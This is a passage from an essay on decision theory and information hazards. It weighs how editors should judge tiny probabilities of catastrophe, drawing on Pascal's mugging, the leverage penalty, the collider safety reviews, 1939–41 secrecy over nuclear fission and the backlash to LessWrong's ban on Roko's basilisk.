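| Ten billion | Just under ten billion | 1 in 500 million |
| 10²⁰ | Almost eight quadrillion | 1 in 400 trillion |
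| None | Eight quadrillion | 1 in 400 trillion |

With the floor on utility at ten billion, counting future generations only slightly more than doubles the harm, although they outnumber the living by about a million to one, but with the floor at 10²⁰ they dominate the calculation, as they do with no floor. So whether tiny risks of extinction should outweigh everything else depends on where the floor is set as well as on whether utility is bounded.

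The mathematics doesn't determine where to set the floor on utility, which is the limit on how bad any outcome can count as being. People can look for their own floor by imagining the worst possible catastrophe and asking how small a chance of it would be worth one certain death to prevent. If the smallest such chance is one in ten billion, their floor is ten billion times as bad as one death.

Near the floor, people become almost indifferent to enormous differences in harm. Suppose L is ten billion, and an editor can publish only one of two papers. The first has a one-in-a-million chance of killing ten trillion people over the whole future, and the second has the same chance of killing 10²⁰, which is ten million times as many. By the formula, the difference is worth only about ten lives, so the editor should choose the second paper if it would also save eleven people. In a starker example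 from Kosonen, a coin toss leads either to a huge number of miserable lives or to someone getting a lollipop. With a floor, it can be better to vastly increase the number of miserable lives in return for a second lollipop.

Even with a floor on value, tiny probabilities can still decide which choice is best. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians are almost certain that the past was wonderful too, but can't rule out a conspiracy to hide past horrors. If the past was wonderful, the world's total value is already near the ceiling, and helping everyone alive adds almost nothing to it. An action that helps a few people only if the conspiracy theory is true might therefore be better than one that helps everyone only if it isn't, even though the theory is almost certainly false.

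A defender of bounded utility can lower the floor so that these oddities arise only with larger numbers, but this makes the theory more vulnerable to muggers. With L at 10⁴⁰, the letter's expected toll is back up to five billion lives. There is a wide range in between, though. With L at 10²⁰, the letter's expected toll is a ten-billionth of a life, while almost all of the loss from extinction still counts.

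### The leverage penalty

Both methods leave the editor's probability estimate unchanged. Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Muggle* argues that the estimate itself is mistaken, developing a suggestion by the economist Robin Hanson. A mugger who tells you that you alone can save N people is claiming that you hold a position of power that very few people can hold.

Suppose each person's fate can be controlled by only one other person. If a trillion people exist, at most a thousand of them can each control the fates of a billion others. So the chance that a randomly chosen person does is at most one in a billion, and in general the chance of controlling N fates is at most 1/N. Yudkowsky allows for up to ten people sharing responsibility for an event, and for each person's fate being decided up to ten times. That raises the limit to 100/N, which is still inversely proportional to N.

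This is called a leverage penalty. Before any evidence, the expected number of people you can affect in this way is at most N × 100/N, or 100, however large N is. In the restriction inequality, p shrinks as H grows, so p·H stays the same. The letter's writer gains nothing by raising the figure from 10⁴⁰ to 10⁴⁵, and can influence the editor only by offering better evidence.

But sometimes no evidence could be good enough. In Yudkowsky's story, the mugger promises to save a googolplex of people (1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros). When the victim refuses to pay, the mugger opens a fiery portal in the sky. The victim still refuses, because the starting probability was about one in a googolplex and it will always be more likely that his neurons have spontaneously rearranged to produce a false experience. The victim, a physicist, later has to reject a colleague's simple equations for dark energy, although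 they fit all the data. If they were true, our descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex of people, and anyone who affected humanity's survival would have too much influence.

Yudkowsky replied that the numbers in ordinary physics are much smaller. He guessed that the galaxies we can reach could support about 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and that this depends on the roughly hundred billion people who have ever lived on Earth. The starting probability of being one of those people is about one in 10⁶⁸. Overcoming that takes about 226 bits of evidence, where each bit is an observation twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. That is as improbable as one particular sequence of 226 coin tosses, and your eyes send your brain about a million bits a second. Everyday experience can therefore convince you that you live on Earth at an influential time. Yudkowsky was still uneasy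 about the cases where nothing could convince you, but he couldn't find a better starting point than penalising claims for both complexity and leverage.

At most one paper can kill everybody, so an author who thinks theirs might is also claiming that it is unusual. Suppose researchers publish a billion papers, and there is a 1% chance that one of them will eventually kill everybody. The average paper then has a one-in-100-billion chance of doing so. That is well below the break-even probability of one in 400 million in the original example, so an author with no special reason for worry should publish.

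But authors usually know what their papers are about, and an author needs only enough evidence to make the danger 250 times more likely than average to reach the break-even probability. A paper that explains how to make a lethal virus spread through the air could easily be that unusual, though a strange argument in a blog post probably isn't. So the penalty severely weakens the mugger's case but only mildly weakens the case of someone with a specific reason to fear a catastrophe on Earth.

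The penalty is less helpful once future generations count. If extinction would mean the loss of eight quadrillion lives, the break-even probability is one in 400 trillion, and even the average paper exceeds that by a factor of 4,000. Little further penalty applies, because anyone who could kill everybody alive would automatically prevent all later generations too. A sensible editor would still publish the average paper, but the reason has to be that it might also help prevent a catastrophe.

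### Giving more weight to the worst cases

The last proposal changes how people combine probabilities and utilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports it with the example of two people who would both rather have one cup of coffee for certain than toss a coin for two cups or none. One can't tolerate a second cup. The other would enjoy the second as much as the first, but wants to be sure of getting some coffee. Expected utility theory can explain the second person's choice only by assuming, falsely, that they value the second cup less than the first.

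The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility allows for both reasons. Ordinary expected utility can be calculated by starting with the utility of the worst outcome and adding each possible improvement multiplied by the probability, x, of doing at least that well. Buchak multiplies each improvement by r(x) instead, where the function r expresses the person's attitude to risk. If r(x) = x, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(x) = x², a half chance of an improvement counts for only a quarter of its value, so the worst outcome has more influence.

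Suppose that publishing an idea has a probability p of causing a catastrophe and otherwise changes nothing. The worst outcome is −H, and the chance of avoiding it is 1 − p. If r(x) = x², the value of publishing is

−H + (1 − p)²·H = −(2p − p²)·H

For small p this is almost exactly −2p·H, twice the usual loss. A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone counts as nearly 16,000 deaths instead of 8,000, and the break-even probability in the original example falls from one in 400 million to about one in 800 million. With r(x) = x¹⁰, the chance would have about ten times its usual weight. A more extreme function, r(x) = 1 − √(1 − x), gives a one-in-a-million chance the weight that expected utility gives to one in a thousand.

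Aversion to worst cases therefore strengthens the argument for restriction, and some precautionary rules go further and depend only on the worst case. But this aversion does not stop the mugger. Beckstead and Thomas point out that utilities multiplied by a different positive number can still grow without limit, so a large enough promise or threat will still outweigh everything else. An editor who accepts Buchak's theory also needs a floor or a threshold.

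Another kind of risk aversion, a dislike of acting without doing any good or of doing harm, counts against restriction. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* uses Buchak's theory to model a wish to avoid the worst states of the world, such as an existential catastrophe, and treats this dislike separately. Restricting an idea with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe will almost certainly prevent nothing, and it has real drawbacks. An editor who strongly dislikes acting for nothing would therefore publish the idea, though one more averse to catastrophe would not.

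It also matters what the worst case is. Pettigrew's *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* argues that, given the values many longtermists hold, a theory that gives extra weight to worse outcomes sometimes recommends hastening extinction. This can happen if the worst possibility is a long future full of suffering, which extinction would rule out. Many people would take this as a reason to reject those values, but Pettigrew is agnostic about what to conclude. For an editor, aversion to worst cases could likewise favour publishing a paper that might help to prevent something worse than the catastrophe it might cause.

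Another worry about theories like Buchak's, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that people who follow them will sometimes turn down free information. This could undermine the case for delaying publication while colleagues test an idea. Defenders answer objections of this kind by arguing either that their theory avoids the problem or that the behaviour is acceptable.

### The rules compared

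The table applies each rule to the original example, in which restriction halves the risk but causes ten deaths. In the first two columns, the idea could kill all eight billion people alive, and specific evidence supports the probability. In the last column, the probability is one in 10³⁰. Eight billion deaths at that probability would not justify restriction under any of these rules, so the column uses the letter's unsupported claim of 10⁴⁰ victims.

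| Rule | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10³⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility without limits | Restrict | Restrict | Restrict |
| Ignore chances below 1 in 10,000 (Buffon) | Restrict | Publish | Publish |
| Ignore chances below 1 in 2 quadrillion (Monton) | Restrict | Restrict | Publish |
| Bounded utility, floor at one million lives | Restrict | Publish | Publish |
| Bounded utility, floor at ten billion lives | Restrict | Restrict | Publish |
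| Leverage penalty | Restrict | Restrict | Publish |
| Risk-weighted utility without limits, r(x) = x² | Restrict | Restrict | Restrict |

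## Estimating the probability of an unprecedented harm

Every verdict in that table depended on a probability, p, that the example assumed. An editor with a real paper has to estimate p, and there are no past cases to count if the catastrophe has never happened.

People sometimes make up the probability of an unprecedented harm. In a published interview with the novelist Pearl Buck, the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said that he would have stopped the first atomic bomb tests if the chance of a global catastrophe from igniting the atmosphere or the oceans had been above three in a million, and that calculations had put it slightly lower. Kent checked the analysis that physicists had written at the time and found convincing reasons to think this would not happen, but no probability and no way to calculate one. Hans Bethe, a leading figure in that work, suggested that Compton had produced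 the figure "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

A rough estimate can still be better than none. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that the engineers who warned about the space shuttle Challenger had no large statistical trials either. People who manage risks often have to estimate probabilities from experts' qualitative judgements, because doing nothing is also a choice. For example, an editor who waits for a better estimate of p withholds the paper in the meantime.

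An estimate is better if it comes with an argument that other people can check. But the argument might be wrong, and allowing for that can raise or lower the estimate.

### When a reassuring argument may be wrong

Suppose a safety report concludes that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that this is only the chance of a catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the soundness of the argument. Either the argument is sound or it isn't (¬A), so the total probability is the sum of two parts:

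P(X) = P(X | A)·P(A) + P(X | ¬A)·P(¬A)

The vertical bar means "given". The report supplies only P(X | A). Suppose the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

The risk is just over one in a million, a thousand times what the report concluded, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. In the original example, the break-even probability was one in 400 million, so this correction would change an editor's decision from publishing to restricting.

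A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw in the report is probably too low. Ord and colleagues cite a study which estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time, even though lives depend on getting them right. Expert physicists can also get a model wrong when the stakes are high. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of four to eight megatons, but they had neglected a reaction involving lithium-7. The bomb yielded 15 megatons, and its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

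The other figure, the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, is much harder to defend. A flawed argument for safety doesn't create a danger; it leaves us with whatever we should have believed without it. That might be quite worrying for a modified virus. But a mistake in a proof that a certain poem will not end the world would make the poem no more frightening than before. If P(X | ¬A) is one in a billion, the formula gives at most one in a billion, however likely the mistake is.

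A flaw in the report could also mean that the true risk is lower than the one in a billion it concluded, but the risk can be only slightly lower and could be much higher. The formula lowers the estimate when an argument is alarming. Suppose someone argues that an idea has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone, the argument has a 1% chance of being sound, and without it we would put the risk at one in a billion. The formula then gives about one in a thousand, which is a hundred times less than the argument claimed but still an enormous risk.

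The formula might be misguided. But Ord and colleagues calculate that even someone who was 90% sure of this, and otherwise accepted the report, should put the risk at about one in ten million, which is still a hundred times the report's figure.

### The collider safety reviews

The Brookhaven collider shows how hard it is to apply this correction. The earlier astronomical argument, based on how often stars explode, put the risk from strangelets below 2 in a billion for each year of operation. If each of the argument's roughly 30 steps had a 1-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%. For the risk from errors to stay below the published bound, the chance of disaster given an error would have to be below about 1 in 1.5 million.

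Another group based its estimate on the Moon's survival through 4.5 billion years of collisions with cosmic rays, the fast particles that arrive from space. Kent reports that their revised bounds on the risk over the collider's ten planned years ranged from 2 in 100 billion to 1 in 100,000, a factor of 500,000, depending on how cautious their assumptions were. In their first version, the group described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew this after Kent criticised it, and stressed that they found the theoretical case against strangelets compelling by itself.

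Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the reasoning from survival. Even if such disasters were common in the universe, all observers would still be living on planets that had escaped them, so our own survival is weaker evidence than it seems. They corrected for this and concluded that the risk from accelerators was below one in a trillion per year, which is lower than the original bound. Ord and colleagues use the episode to show that experts can miss errors in important safety arguments, but it also shows that a flawed argument can have a true conclusion.

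The collider made its last collisions on 6 February 2026 (Brookhaven National Laboratory, *A Smashing Success*, 2026). It had made more than 300 trillion collisions in total, according to the public radio station WSHU (2026). The Earth's survival is little evidence of which estimate was right, because the collider would almost certainly have done no harm even if the risk had been one in a million.

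CERN faced similar fears about its Large Hadron Collider, especially that it might create microscopic black holes. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, calculated that cosmic rays had carried out the equivalent of about 100,000 complete LHC programmes on the Earth, a billion on the Sun, and 10³¹ in the visible universe. They acknowledged, however, that a black hole made by a cosmic ray would usually be moving fast and might pass straight through the Earth, while one made in a collider could be slow enough to stay.

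They therefore gave several layers of argument. Physicists expect such black holes to decay almost at once. If some were stable, most would carry an electric charge, so the Earth and the Sun would have stopped the ones that cosmic rays made and collected billions of them by now, yet both survive. If they were stable and uncharged, very dense stars would have stopped them, and any kind that could destroy the Earth quickly would have destroyed those stars, which still exist. The review concluded that the black holes presented "no conceivable danger".

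Layers like these are the best protection against model error. If two independent arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. In the earlier example, a second argument would bring the risk back down from one in a million to about two in a billion. But safety arguments are seldom fully independent. They may share a theory, or come from people who hope for the same answer. For example, Michelangelo Mangano co-wrote both CERN's review and the paper behind its main argument about black holes. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), CERN's previous safety report in 2003 had relied on black holes evaporating, and the 2008 review fell back almost entirely on cosmic rays. The main argument changed but the conclusion didn't, which could mean that the collider was safe for several reasons, or that the reviewers were looking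 for reasons to call it safe.

Ord and colleagues praised the layered approach but thought more work was needed. Suppose society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the collider. Even if the safety case had only a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume this without a substantial argument. A physicist could reply that most flaws would be small. Even if the estimated rate of cosmic rays were wrong by a factor of a million, there would still have been an enormous number of natural collisions. Only flaws that defeated every layer at once would matter, and they are probably much rarer than flaws in general.

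Some probabilities are too small for any argument to support. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano, in a talk, put the chance of a black-hole disaster below one in 10⁴⁰. Even if the physics implies this figure, anyone who gives it as the overall probability must be practically certain that nobody has made a relevant mistake.

### Pulling a speculative estimate towards ordinary experience

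People who worry about an idea can also make mistakes, and such mistakes are often why an estimated effect is huge. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained why in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). A restaurant with three reviews averaging five stars is probably not better than one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. A website that ranks beers adjusts for this by adding ten imaginary reviews to every beer, each at the site's average score of 3.66. A beer with three five-star reviews then scores 3.97, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores about 4.70.

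The same adjustment works when there are no reviews to count. Start with a prior, a distribution that describes how much good or harm actions of this type usually do. Suppose it is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean m and standard deviation σ, which measures its spread. Someone then produces an estimate E, whose error is also normal, with standard deviation τ. The best guess is an average of m and E, each weighted by the inverse of its variance (the square of its standard deviation):

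adjusted estimate = (m/σ² + E/τ²) / (1/σ² + 1/τ²)

If m is 0 and σ is 1, this simplifies to E / (1 + τ²). A precise estimate hardly changes, but noisier ones shrink towards 0. An estimate of 10 becomes 8 if τ is 0.5, 5 if τ is 1, and about 0.1 if τ is 10.

Karnofsky applied this to Pascal's mugging. If someone claims an effect of size X, but the estimate is so rough that the true value could easily be 0 or 2X, then τ is about X and the adjusted estimate is X / (X² + 1). The table compares this with giving the claim a 1-in-10,000 chance of being right.

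| Claimed effect, X | 1-in-10,000 chance of being right | Normal adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.000001 |

If the chance that a claim is right stays fixed, a bigger claim always gets more weight. Under the normal adjustment, exaggeration reduces the weight a claim gets once X is above 1. An editor who used this adjustment would pay less attention to the letter about 10⁴⁰ tortured people than to one about a single kidnapping.

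Toby Ord, who co-wrote *Probing the Improbable*, replied in the comments on Karnofsky's post. He agreed that people should adjust estimates towards a prior, but denied that the prior is normal in cases like the mugging or the collider. Karnofsky objected that Ord's paper used a method Karnofsky had warned against, giving an argument some chance of being wrong and multiplying. They disagree about how quickly larger effects become rarer. In a normal distribution they become rarer extremely fast, so a noisy estimate cannot make a vast effect credible. If very large effects are only somewhat rarer than large ones, a modest amount of evidence can be enough to make a vast effect credible.

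Kaas (2013), in *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, developed this reply at length. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute) paid for the work and had an interest in the answer, since it was raising money to reduce risks from AI. In Karnofsky's model, an effect ten standard deviations from the mean is about 10²² times less likely than an average one. Kaas argued that we have no good reason to be so sure that such effects are this unlikely. A normal prior would also have made some real successes almost impossible, such as vaccinating children in poor countries, which saves lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical spending on saving lives in rich ones.

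Kaas tried a less extreme prior, in which one charity in 1,000 can save at least 1,000 lives for a million dollars, and one in a million can save at least 100,000. Under this prior, an effect a hundred times larger is a thousand times rarer. After allowing for the larger effect, the prior counts against the larger claim only by a factor of ten, which fairly ordinary evidence can overcome. Strong evidence can overcome far worse odds. When you run into a friend in a foreign city, the odds against it being that person may have been billions to one, but you soon become sure that it is.

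Asteroids are Kaas's example of an existential risk with good evidence. Impacts as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs happen about once in 100 million years, which is a probability of about one in a million per century. If each would kill everyone, preventing them for a century would save about 10,000 existing lives on average. This probability is small, but it is based on a physical process that has occurred many times, so there is little reason to lower it.

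Kaas also warned against counting a prior twice. A cautious biologist who estimates a one-in-a-million chance of disaster may already have taken into account that most frightening papers turn out to be harmless. If so, an editor who reduces the estimate for the same reason will make it too low.

Both men rejected the mugger's argument, and Kaas acknowledged that Karnofsky had explicitly opposed only arguments of the form "if there's even a chance". Shrinkage is a good reason to give little weight to an unsupported claim about a dangerous idea, but it doesn't show that every claim about extinction is negligible.

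Choosing a prior for ideas is also hard. Statisticians have a rule of thumb that if something has not happened in n independent trials, we can be about 95% confident that its probability per trial is below 3/n. If thirty million papers have appeared and none has killed everyone, the chance for a typical paper is probably below one in ten million. But perhaps only thirty of them gave experts a specific reason to fear extinction. For papers like those, the same record shows only that the chance is probably below one in ten. Tegmark and Bostrom's reasoning implies that even this limit is too reassuring, because if a paper had killed everyone, nobody would be alive to record it.

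### When nobody can tell which way the risk runs

So far the uncertainty has been about the size of p. In some cases nobody can even tell whether publication makes a catastrophe more or less likely, as a LessWrong critic said of Roko's post.

Greaves's *Cluelessness* distinguishes two situations in which we can't foresee an act's long-term effects. In the first, you help an old lady across the road, which slightly delays her and everyone behind you. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of a few seconds changes which sperm fertilises the egg. A different child is born, whose descendants may include a murderous dictator in the 22nd century.

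Greaves shows that these effects probably don't cancel out. They add up like the steps of a walk in which each step goes left or right at random. The typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps, so after a million steps the walker is usually hundreds of steps away. The distant effects of helping the lady, whether good or bad, are therefore likely to be far larger than the benefit to her.

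Their expected values do cancel. For every story in which helping her leads to a dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which walking past does. We have no reason to favour either, so we should give them the same probability, and together they add nothing to the expected value of helping. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness. The philosopher James Lenman objects that we aren't entitled to treat possibilities as equally likely just because we can't tell them apart. That rule certainly fails in some cases. If we know nothing about a book's colour, the rule seems to make the chance of red one half when the options are red and not red, but one in ten when we list ten colours. Greaves replies that this only shows the rule needs limits, and that it is clearly right when two stories match exactly.

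Ord and colleagues use the same idea to explain why their formula doesn't forbid dropping pencils. Nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world, but without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so.

Complex cluelessness is more troublesome. It arises when we have some reasons to think that one option will have much better long-term effects, other reasons to think that the alternative will, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves gives the example of giving people bednets. The nets save children from malaria, which probably changes the future size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that this would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments are not symmetrical, so we have no justification for giving them equal weight.

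Greaves tentatively suggests that in such cases people should hold a range of probabilities instead of one. Suppose an editor thinks publication could raise the chance of everyone dying by up to one in a million, or lower it by as much. The expected effect then ranges from 8,000 deaths to 8,000 lives saved. On the most liberal rule Greaves considers, an option is permissible unless some other option is better at every point in the range, so the editor may either publish or restrict. On a stricter rule, an option is permissible only if no alternative is better at any point in the range, so neither publishing nor restricting is permissible.

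The two kinds of cluelessness call for different decisions. If the remote effects cancel exactly, the editor can ignore them and should publish a paper that will certainly save ten lives. If the evidence about those effects is mixed, saving ten lives, or even a hundred, does not settle whether to publish. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes. Real cases do tend to be messy. Even stopping for the old lady might set an example of kindness, which is a small reason to expect good effects rather than bad.

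Greaves counts even extremely unlikely effects as relevant whenever the choice changes their probability in a definite way, so a low probability alone doesn't make an effect cancel out. Detailed instructions for making a lethal virus make it easier to produce one, and there is no matching reason to think that lacking the instructions would make it easier, so these two possibilities don't cancel. The instructions may also help someone design a vaccine, so the case can still be complex, but the editor then has two specific claims to investigate. This also answers the symmetry objection from 2010 more precisely, because good and bad outcomes cancel only when the evidence for them matches too.

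### What a claimed hazard must show

Someone who wants an idea restricted should therefore be able to describe how it could cause the harm, give evidence for the steps involved, and explain why publishing it makes the harm more likely than withholding it does, because otherwise their estimate of p is mostly made up.

The feared strangelet disaster at Brookhaven at least had a specific mechanism. Kent lists five things that all had to be true: strange matter is stable, some negatively charged lumps of it are stable enough to last, the collider can make them, they survive being slowed down, and they then absorb ordinary matter without stopping. Physicists could examine each claim, and they generally found the arguments against the first three convincing. It was also fairly clear that keeping the collider off would reduce the risk, since it could then make no strangelets. Kent did allow that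 the collider's discoveries might have some small chance of saving many lives, which a complete calculation would include.

Breaking a danger into steps can also make it look too small. If someone gave each of the five steps a 1-in-100 chance and multiplied, the answer would be one in ten billion. But Kent notes that if the first three were true, the last two would be plausible. If those two are given a chance of one half each, the answer becomes one in four million, 2,500 times higher. Each probability has to assume that the earlier steps have happened. The total must also include other routes to the same disaster.

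The letter to the journal editor meets none of the criteria. Roko's post described a mechanism, but most readers rejected it, and the post might have made the harm less likely by discouraging people from building that kind of AI.

Passing this test doesn't give an exact value for p, but an editor only has to know whether p is above or below the break-even probability. In Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015), the journalist Dylan Matthews doubts that anyone can tell whether a charity lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by one in 10¹⁷ or by something unimaginably smaller, and he is surely right about numbers like those. But if a biologist can defend a range from one in 100,000 to one in ten million, every value in it is above one in 400 million and so favours restriction in the original example. If the range extends down to one in a trillion, the biologist and the editor can look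 for the step that causes most of the uncertainty and try to test it.

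## Whether restriction prevents the harm

A biologist may convince an editor that a paper is dangerous without showing that rejecting it would make anyone safer. The benefit of rejecting it depends on s, the share of the risk that restriction removes. Rejection may not prevent the harm if someone else publishes the same result, the rejection draws attention to it, or one of the people who already know it talks.

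### Rediscovery

Researchers who have read the same earlier work often reach the same result at about the same time. If someone else will publish an idea anyway, restriction only delays the danger, and the value of the delay depends on what happens in the meantime.

Suppose a method for making a weapon is equally dangerous every year until a defence exists. The defence will take 20 years to develop, and another group will publish the method in two years. Withholding the method now removes two of the 20 dangerous years, so s is 0.1. If the defence will instead be ready in two years, the same delay removes all the danger and s is 1. But if nobody will start work on a defence until they read about the method, the delay only postpones the 20 dangerous years, and s is about 0.

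### Secrecy over nuclear fission

Physicists faced this problem in 1939, after the discovery that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus. If each split released enough new neutrons to split other nuclei, a chain reaction might follow, and perhaps a bomb. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes how the physicist Leo Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep their work on fission quiet. Fermi thought a chain reaction unlikely and replied "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that both of them wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down a remote possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

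By mid-March, the Columbia group and a Paris group led by Frédéric Joliot had both found that fission releases neutrons. Joliot's group published. Fermi disliked secrecy but went along with the majority of his colleagues and asked the *Physical Review* to hold the Columbia papers.

Szilard and his friends then tried to persuade everyone else. Under their plan, authors would still send papers to journals, to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange copies privately. Two leading British physicists promised their support, and a group in Washington agreed to hold back its results. Niels Bohr went along with the plan, although he doubted that anyone could hide important results from military experts.

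Joliot refused, and on 7 April his group sent *Nature* an estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). The journal printed it two weeks later. According to Weart, this convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility and set off official research programmes in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union. The Columbia physicists gave up and published too. Joliot's refusal defeated the plan even though almost everyone Szilard's group had approached had agreed to it.

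Joliot had some good reasons. He thought a bomb was many years away, which was true of the only kind that anyone had then seriously considered. He expected copies of the papers to reach Germany whatever the laboratories promised. He also expected somebody else to publish first, in which case his group might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power. A mistaken press release had led the French to think that the key result was already public in America. A scientist who expects others to publish has little reason to keep quiet, and if enough scientists think this way, some will publish. The French had heard only from two refugees with no great standing at Columbia, and Weart suggests that they might have taken the plan more seriously if Fermi or Bohr had written to them.

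Later attempts at secrecy were more successful. Scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission when war began in September 1939. In America, Fermi and Herbert Anderson found in spring 1940 that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the measurement, but a senior colleague persuaded him to keep it secret. German scientists measured carbon later that year and wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never got enough of it.

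Weart thinks that publishing the carbon figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. If so, secrecy worked because the Germans had measured carbon inaccurately and an American paper could have corrected them. Had their measurement been accurate, withholding the figure would have achieved almost nothing. The secrecy also left the British, who were on the same side, thinking carbon was an unlikely choice.

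Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to withhold a paper on how a reactor could make a new element, later named plutonium, that would be suitable for a bomb. But in June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, published the first step of the process. They had not noticed that their work had anything to do with fission. This kind of accident is hard to guard against, because warning people not to publish something usually means telling them what it is.

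After scientists protested about the Berkeley paper, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin got journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists that chose which ones to hold back. The government took no part. Within weeks the committee controlled what American journals printed about fission.

By February 1941 it was too late to hide the possibility of a nuclear chain reaction. That month, in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, the Soviet physicist Maslov (1941) argued for military work on atomic energy, citing recent papers, most of them from abroad, as evidence that such a reaction was possible.

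Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the army, then noticed that recent American, British and German journals did not mention fission at all. He correctly guessed from this that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin and urged him to build one, according to *Stalin, Fuchs and the Soviet Bombs*, a 1990 letter to the magazine *Physics Today*. The news site Scientific Russia adds that the army recalled him from the front in 1943, once Soviet intelligence had confirmed that the West had a nuclear project. Breit's committee had let some harmless papers through, but evidently not enough to hide the gap.

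Soviet spies also obtained a great deal of detailed information, according to documents that Russian intelligence released in 1992 (Nuclear Weapon Archive, *Soviet Atomic Espionage During World War II*). After the war, a group of former Manhattan Project scientists argued that there was "no secret to be kept". They thought Soviet scientists were just as capable as American ones, and that secrecy could at best slow them down slightly (Physics Today, *A tale of openness and secrecy*, 2012). The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

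Nobody knows how long that would have taken if the Americans had published everything, or if there had been no spies, so we can't work out s from this history. But s probably varied widely between secrets. It was close to 0 for the possibility of a chain reaction, which anyone could read about in *Nature*, and higher for the carbon figure, which the physicists had kept out of print from the start.

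### Bans that attract attention

Restricting an idea sometimes leads more people to learn it. This is often called the Streisand effect, after the singer Barbra Streisand, whose lawsuit over an aerial photograph of her house made the photograph famous.

LessWrong's ban on Roko's basilisk seems to have had this effect. A few months after the ban, someone described the affair on RationalWiki, a site critical of LessWrong, and that account was the main source of information about the post for several years. In 2014 the basilisk appeared in the popular web comic *xkcd* and in a *Slate* article. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* traces how other websites then repeated the mistaken story that the argument was a way to get people to support AI research.

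The same post argues that if someone might have been able to repair Roko's argument, Yudkowsky should not have rebuked him loudly in a public thread. It adds that if nobody could, continuing the ban was a poor way to teach people to be careful with real hazards.

A small chance of this sort of publicity can cancel out the benefit of a ban. Suppose 1,000 people would read a post if moderators left it alone, and only 100 if they deleted it quietly. If the risk is proportional to the number of readers, a quiet deletion removes 90% of it, so s is 0.9. If the deletion instead causes a scandal that brings in 100,000 readers, the risk is a hundred times what it would have been had the post been left alone, and s is −99. Deletion therefore increases the expected risk if the chance of a scandal is above about 0.9%.

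Moderators can reduce that chance by being discreet. A commenter under *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* pointed out that Reddit removes comments without telling the people who wrote them, and said that a technology forum there had automatically removed every post about Tesla for over a year before anyone noticed. Another commenter doubted that this would fool active users, who would wonder why nobody replied to them. A secret rule is also hard to appeal against, so discretion may raise C as well as s.

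The same commenter noticed a problem with judging censorship by its famous failures: "if censorship works, you will never hear about it." Perhaps it works 99% of the time. Then of 1,000 restrictions, 990 would succeed and ten would fail. If the public hears about every failure but only one success in a hundred, it will know of ten failures and about ten successes. Restriction will seem to fail about half the time, although the true failure rate is 1%.

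This doesn't show that restriction usually works, since some failures are invisible too. A hostile government that rediscovers an idea will probably not announce it, and the documents on Soviet spying took about 50 years to come out. A fairer test would start from a complete list of restrictions, such as all the papers that Breit's committee held back, and count how many of the results turned up elsewhere. Without such evidence, an editor should not assume that a ban will backfire just because LessWrong's did.

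### The unilateralist's curse

Another commenter wondered whether, for every Roko, 99 other people had thought of a dangerous idea and kept it to themselves. If so, their restraint achieved little, because an idea becomes public as soon as one person publishes it.

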